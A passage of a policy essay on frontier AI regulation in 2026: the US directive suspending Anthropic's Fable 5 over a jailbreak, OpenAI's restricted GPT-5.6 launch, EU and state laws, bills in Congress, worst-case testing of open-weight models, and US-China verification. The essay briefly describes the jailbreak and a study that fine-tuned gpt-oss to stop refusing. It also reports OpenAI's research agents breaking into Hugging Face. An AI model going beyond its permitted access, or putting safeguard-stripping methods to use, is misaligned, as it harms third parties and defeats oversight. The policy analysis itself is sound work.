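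Neither fits very well. Section 744.22 applies to a short list of countries, including China and Russia, whereas the directive covered foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers, not the weights. In its published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't have that power yet.

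The department's best reply is probably that foreigners can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because the same regulations let a company give a foreigner in the US a finished program without the licence needed to share its source code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department dropped the requirement a week later, which left the customer little to sue over.

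The public evidence of danger was thin. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials gave only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, in which the user asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release anything.

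Anthropic had an interest in playing the jailbreak down. But it later reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government may have had undisclosed intelligence that outsiders cannot assess.

Officials approved the models' return in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Until then, the partners had probably used Mythos Preview, because the directive did not restrict Anthropic's other models. Fable 5 could not return until the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s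 Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports.

The change users saw was the new classifier against that jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, so if the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from that model, the 19 days added very little safety.

### GPT-5.6 and its first customers

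OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, after showing it to the government for about a month, it announced a limited preview instead. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release, but didn't expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

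No legal power compelled OpenAI to limit its model's release when the Trump administration asked. Fortune (2026) noted that the company described its position as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. Still, OpenAI wrote in its announcement that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who could use them. It agreed because it considered this the surest way to a broad release within weeks, and it wanted to help design a repeatable process for later models. Altman had already told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

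### Licensing in practice

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. His reasons, given in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, are that the administration now determines what standard a new model has to meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access. No single step created a licence, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its best product in an evening will feel pressure to comply with the government's next request.

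Officials have said much the same. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if the companies don't follow the order's pathway, S&P Global (2026) reports. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The commitment seems to cover future models as well as these two.

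OpenAI may not have cooperated purely out of fear, since a source told Axios that the company was already working with the administration on the release before the action against Anthropic. But that earlier work doesn't explain why OpenAI accepted tighter limits than it had expected.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and didn't publish it. As a result, according to Conner, outsiders don't know, among other things, which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing a model with other governments. Such a restriction could matter a good deal for safety, since the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Developers outside the small group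 that has seen it can't tell whether it will cover their next model, so they can't plan the stages of that model's release.

### What the written laws require

Legislators in Europe and several US states have taken the more conventional approach of publishing their rules. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

| | Report | Test | Permission to release | Internal deployment |
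|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, to the regulator | Yes, the developer must test | No, but the regulator can restrict or recall a model | Mostly not |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, a risk report around the time a model goes on sale | Yes, often with outside evaluators | No | Partly, while a model is on its way to market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, to the public and the state | No prescribed test | No | Yes, through reports to the state |
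| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, much as in California | No prescribed test | No | Yes, much as in California |
| June 2026 order and framework | Unpublished | Yes, classified | Not on paper | Not in the order |

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice gives companies a detailed way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

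California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law allows 72 hours. Anthropic supported both laws and a similar one in Illinois. It regards them as transparency measures suited to a time when nobody knew what form the risks would take, and now considers transparency insufficient.

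The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is €1.2 billion for a company with €40 billion in sales. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than a short delay would cost a leading developer.

California's rules cover internal deployment better. A large developer there must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The European duties depend mostly on whether a model is on the market or on its way there, so they probably wouldn't have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and the federal review wouldn't have covered it either. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three days after the news that GPT-5.6 could go on general sale. The government had spent weeks deciding who could buy GPT-5.6, but the research model, which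 was never for sale, posed the more urgent danger.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants a law that would cover this gap. In June, Anthropic had proposed a system modelled on aviation: outside testing of the most powerful models, and a government power to block their release. That power would have extended only to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. By the end of November, Amodei's outline reached into training and internal use as well. Its five principles, as summarised by Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

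- **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed private body would test models and could block both releases and internal training. Auditors would also stage cyberattacks to see how well a company protects its weights.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to admit them, which they now do by choice.
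- **A speed limit.** A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing.** The government would stop models from passing set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

On current forecasts, the waiting period would delay the most advanced systems by only a few months, but every US competitor would have to observe it, which no company can impose on its rivals.

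Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can be stricter (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). And he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, agrees with him on both. These positions are some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic simply wants rules it already meets, since a company with that aim would ask for one national standard and immunity for anyone who meets it.

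Companies will look for the most lenient of the licensed private testers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June proposal addressed this problem by having evaluators rated and assigned to companies, and by requiring at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer.

### Three proposals in Congress

As of 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in what else a developer would face:

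| Proposal | Sponsor | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

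The MONITOR Act comes closest to a true licence. The SAFE AI Act is closest to Amodei's outline, and is the only one of the three described as allowing limits on the pace of development. The FRONTIER Act would burden companies least in a normal year. But a regulator that can block a model and has no binding standards for judging it may decide case by case, as the Commerce Department did in June.

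Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold in that time. Such a delay would make the waiting periods and evaluators in Amodei's outline much less useful, so any bill probably needs some temporary powers from the first day.

### What a government can add

The clearest change is enforcement. Anthropic removed two models the day it received the directive, even though it believed the government was mistaken. No voluntary agreement among developers has produced anything comparable.

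A government can also hold all domestic competitors to the same rule, so that none of them can justify a release by saying another would release the model anyway. It also gives a second opinion on each release. In the earlier example of five developers who each decide alone, the chance of at least one wrong release was 41%. A regulator that independently missed a fifth of their mistakes would reduce that chance to just under 10%. The gain would be smaller if the regulator relied on the developers' own tests, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

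The events of June are weak evidence that the government treats rivals equally. It restricted both leading companies within two weeks, but it ordered Anthropic to withdraw a product people were already using and only asked OpenAI to delay one they did not yet have. It also did not restrict GPT-5.5, although according to Anthropic that model could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. Treating rivals equally would require applying the same test to all their models, including those already on sale.

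Secret intelligence is the government's hardest advantage to assess. Spy agencies may know which groups are trying to steal a model or what they plan to do with it, and developers can't easily train for a classified benchmark. Kessler told the House committee that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. But the value of secret knowledge depends on whether someone can challenge it, and in June even the company concerned didn't get the specifics in writing.

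### What can go wrong

Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the directive against Anthropic, and said that no such review was required. An ordinary export licence application also goes to the departments of State, Defense and Energy, so a directive that took a product away from hundreds of millions of people faced fewer checks than a request to ship a single controlled item. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed a failure to hire experts in advance, according to PYMNTS.

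Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the company's dealings with the Defense Department when it singled out Anthropic's models for export controls. Conner imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a model that competes with one of his family's investments. Nothing that happened in June proves favouritism. OpenAI faced restrictions too, and Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks. But even if the government treated the two companies alike, it can't show that without published criteria.

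Established companies can capture a regulator by writing rules that only they can afford to follow, or through easy access to its officials. Mayer Brown, citing press reports, writes that the directive came after a US company whose researchers had found a way past the safeguards approached senior officials. Anthropic's account of the new classifier refers to "the Amazon report". The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House; Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon sells Anthropic's models and was among the first to get Mythos Preview. A responsible partner should report a jailbreak, but a small security firm with the same finding would have had trouble reaching anyone who could act on it, and a less scrupulous company could use the same access against a competitor.

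Review was not especially slow in June, when officials were dealing with only two companies. GPT-5.6 spent about a month in government previews and 12 days in limited release. Delays could grow quickly with more submissions. A team that examines one model at a time for 30 days can handle about 12 a year. If five developers each submitted a model every two months, the team would receive 30 a year, and by the end of the first year the queue would be 18 months long. Developers would have finished models in internal use throughout that wait. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions of this kind could also help Chinese competitors, who don't have to wait.

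Most of these faults come from the way the administration acted rather than from the power to block a model. Anthropic itself supports such a power if Congress sets out a fair and transparent process for using it. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. An automatic time limit would also help. If the June directive had been set to lapse after 14 days unless the government published its reasons, the Commerce Department could still have acted in an evening, but it would have had to publish those reasons by 26 June to keep the directive in force.

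## Can the rules reach downloadable models and developers in other countries?

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 off the market in an evening because Anthropic could switch it off. Nobody can switch off GLM-5.3, because anyone has been able to download its weights since August. Its developer, Z.ai, is in Beijing, outside the reach of most American rules. These two problems mostly occur together because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models.

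### What a developer gives up with the weights

A developer that publishes weights can no longer revoke access, see what people do with the model, or stop them from removing its safeguards. When Fable 5 returned in July, every user got the new classifier at once. An open-weight developer that learns of a similar weakness can publish a fixed version, but anyone can keep using the old one.

A licence is a poor substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence banned military use. A company that trains a downloaded model on its own documents may also weaken the safeguards by accident, and standard tests may not detect the change.

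### Stages before the download

A developer can still offer the model through an interface first and publish the weights later. Moonshot AI planned to wait 11 days with Kimi K3, and Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3. During this wait, outsiders can measure the model's abilities and maintainers can patch software. The developer learns less about how safe the published model will be, because users can remove the safeguards once they have the weights. Two weeks is also short, since Anthropic's average time to patch one serious flaw was about that long. If the developer has already promised a date for the weights, it needs to be willing to miss it.

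Another option is to let only verified researchers download the weights, but one careless or dishonest recipient can make them public. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were on a public forum about a week later. It is safer to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let researchers examine and retrain the model there.

### Testing the worst version: gpt-oss

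In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Developers had usually tested whether the version they were about to publish refused dangerous requests, but a determined attacker would retrain the model before making such requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of the larger model and tested it.

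They imitated an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Zhang argues that open-weight developers should always specify the attacker before testing, because otherwise nobody can tell which attackers a reassuring result applies to.

The study had four steps:

1. **Remove the refusals.** The team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. It could do this without making the model worse at general science questions.
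2. **Improve its biology.** The model practised with a web browser on sets of biology questions. It also learned to find mistakes that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory protocols.
3. **Improve its hacking.** The model trained on 264 puzzles from security competitions. The team blocked websites that contained the answers.
4. **Compare it with other models.** These were o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold, and, for biology, open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2.

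In biology, the retrained model improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

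In hacking, the extra training hardly helped. No model, including o3, could complete any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from weak general skills. For example, it wasted time on slow commands or gave up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts per puzzle. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

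OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish.

#### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether the cut mattered, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. The two scored about the same in biology, so the cut had no visible effect.

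Filtering training data more thoroughly might work better. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper cited by Wallace and colleagues, argues that filtering can build safeguards that resist tampering. But a model with a browser can look up some of the information that was filtered out, and browsing accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. Filtering is less promising in cybersecurity, because a model's hacking ability comes largely from programming skills that its developer wants it to have.

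#### How far to trust the result

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated gpt-oss's relative danger, since the team didn't retrain the other models. But the estimate of absolute danger may be too low, because the training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and the hacking data included no real flaws that were unknown at the time. An attacker with better data and software might get further. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

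Released weights also remain available while methods for improving them get better. Suppose the most dangerous version of a model scores 60 on a test where the threshold for High is 75, and new techniques add a point a month. The model reaches the threshold after 15 months, and its developer can't withdraw it. An open-weight release therefore needs a larger safety margin than a hosted one, which the developer can test again and restrict.

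### Open-weight releases since then

The reassuring result for gpt-oss soon became a poor guide to open-weight models in general. By December 2025, a DeepSeek model had outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests, according to Zhang. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. The two studies used different simulations, but Wallace and colleagues had rated four of their five as easy, and gpt-oss couldn't complete any of them unaided.

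Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They suggested research into making models hard to retrain for particular tasks, and more investment in society's defences. Until such methods work, a developer whose model fails a worst-case test can only keep the weights private and offer the model as a hosted service, which helps until someone else publishes an equivalent.

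American and European companies are still publishing weights. Paris-based Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese models.

European law applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The Code of Practice acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor after release, so it emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand, as Özcan and colleagues describe. A regulator could order companies in Europe to stop offering a dangerous open-weight model, but it couldn't delete the copies on people's own computers.

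### How Chinese developers decide

The leading Chinese developers usually publish a model's weights as the last stage of a release, soon after the first. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can change its schedule after seeing what a model can do, but outsiders can't tell which result would have made Z.ai keep the weights private. METR credits twelve developers with a safety framework, and none of them is Chinese.

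China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues described them in 2025 as mainly about content control, intellectual property and user rights, and less about testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't control what someone in another country does with downloaded weights.

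The Chinese government could probably stop a release. It has a commercial reason not to, since open weights help Chinese companies win users around the world. But it also has a reason to worry, because an attacker can use GLM-5.3 against a Chinese hospital as easily as against an American one. This danger gives the Chinese and American governments something to discuss even if neither trusts the other.

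### Is the American lead long enough?

In November, Amodei argued for pacing AI development at home and cooperating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. He combines these measures because a country that slows down alone loses its lead.

Suppose China is nine months behind and the US slows to half speed. If China keeps its pace, it catches up after 18 months. In that time the US makes progress that would have taken nine months at its old speed, so it gains nine months for safety work. If export controls slow China to three-quarters of its former speed, China takes 36 months to catch up and the US gains 18 months.

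Anthropic attributes the lead in computing to both innovation and export controls, and says the main task is not to waste it. Under favourable assumptions, export controls could provide the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

Lifland expects the necessary slowdown to last longer than the US lead, and he criticises Amodei for seeming to think that a domestic slowdown could be enough. He would pause AI research first and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would also try to hold back China's progress. He and Amodei therefore agree that the US may need to put pressure on China. They disagree mainly about how much time alignment needs, and the illustration suggests that Lifland is right about the deal if it needs five years.

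Export controls may also make a deal harder to reach. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that AI chips and export controls were still major points of dispute after the presidents met in November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new US restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the improved relationship. But a government that had already lifted its controls would have less to offer in return for a slowdown.

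#### Open release as a check on power

Supporters of open weights worry about who would control the pace of release. If a few American companies keep the best models on their own servers, everyone else depends on those companies and on the US government. The June directive, for example, required a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5. A rule like that can't take away a model that a foreign university has already downloaded.

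Open-source AI has wide support. The declaration from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 endorsed it, with 64 signatories, though the US and the UK did not sign. Özcan and colleagues also cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software site GitHub in 2024, 98% more than a year earlier, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

But downloads spread the use of models more than they spread control over AI. Few organisations can afford the hardware to run a trillion-parameter model well, and fewer can train its successor. The argument for publishing models is more convincing for those that pass a worst-case test than for those that can build working exploits, because publishing an exploit-building model gives criminals that ability too. Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which a model's openness depends on how well its developer has demonstrated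 its safety. This would need a common standard, because otherwise one company could publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit any model.

| Date in 2026 | Understanding | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Yes, in each government's own summary |
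| 19 November | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump; AI "always under human control", according to China | Only in China's account, as a general principle |
| 20 November, when the US announced it | Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | Not in any statement released after the talks |

The first discussion in the US-China AI dialogue took place as part of trade negotiations shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists eight outcomes of the visit, with the AI dialogue seventh.

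ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are almost identical. The White House wrote "SI" instead of "AI" and expected the next exchange "by" November, while China expected it "in" November. Neither version defines an incident or commits either government to any restraint on training or release.

The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have suspected an attack by the US government. Washington could have used the channel to explain, but only once it knew what had happened. OpenAI didn't begin the investigation that uncovered the agents until eight days after the break-in, so the channel would work better if developers had to monitor their models and report incidents quickly.

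When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global AI regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC about the presidents' understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

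### What could each side check?

A slowdown agreement would need more than good intentions, because each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Some promises are much easier to check than others:

| Promise | What inspectors could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish weights above a certain capability | Download sites, and tests of any published model | A deliberate release disguised as a leak |
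| To limit the number of advanced chips | Sales records, serial numbers and visits to data centres | Smuggled chips and undeclared domestic production |
| To limit the size of training runs | Power use, satellite images and computing records | Efficient methods, and runs split between sites |
| To wait before using a new model for research | Usage records and hashes of checkpoints | A secret copy or project |
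| To keep humans involved in military decisions | Very little without access to weapons systems | A software change that removes the human |

The promise about weights is the easiest to check because everyone can see a public release. Inspectors couldn't undo a breach, but they would know about it almost immediately. The military understanding, the most specific commitment officials have described, is the hardest to check.

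Very large training runs are difficult to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a run of 10²⁷ calculations needs about 320,000 chips to finish in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 450 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. A run of 10²⁵ calculations, the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would need only about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts.

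Better methods would make a fixed limit harder to enforce over time. If the computing needed for a given result halves every six months, matching the larger run would take only about 20,000 chips and 28 megawatts after two years, so an agreement would have to lower its limit regularly. It would also have to cover training after the first stage, since Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training the base of GLM-5.2.

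Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for. A data centre can run models for customers one week and train a new model the next. To enforce the cap on research computing that the AI Futures Project favours, inspectors would have to tell these uses apart, and they would need records that companies and governments regard as secret. American developers already limit what their own evaluators can see, so Chinese inspectors would probably be shown much less.

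Verification methods will take time to develop, and the US and Chinese governments could start before they agree on a slowdown. The think tank IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical means of verification together. As a modest first test, each side could declare one large data centre and let the other try to confirm its chip count and power use without seeing any model weights.
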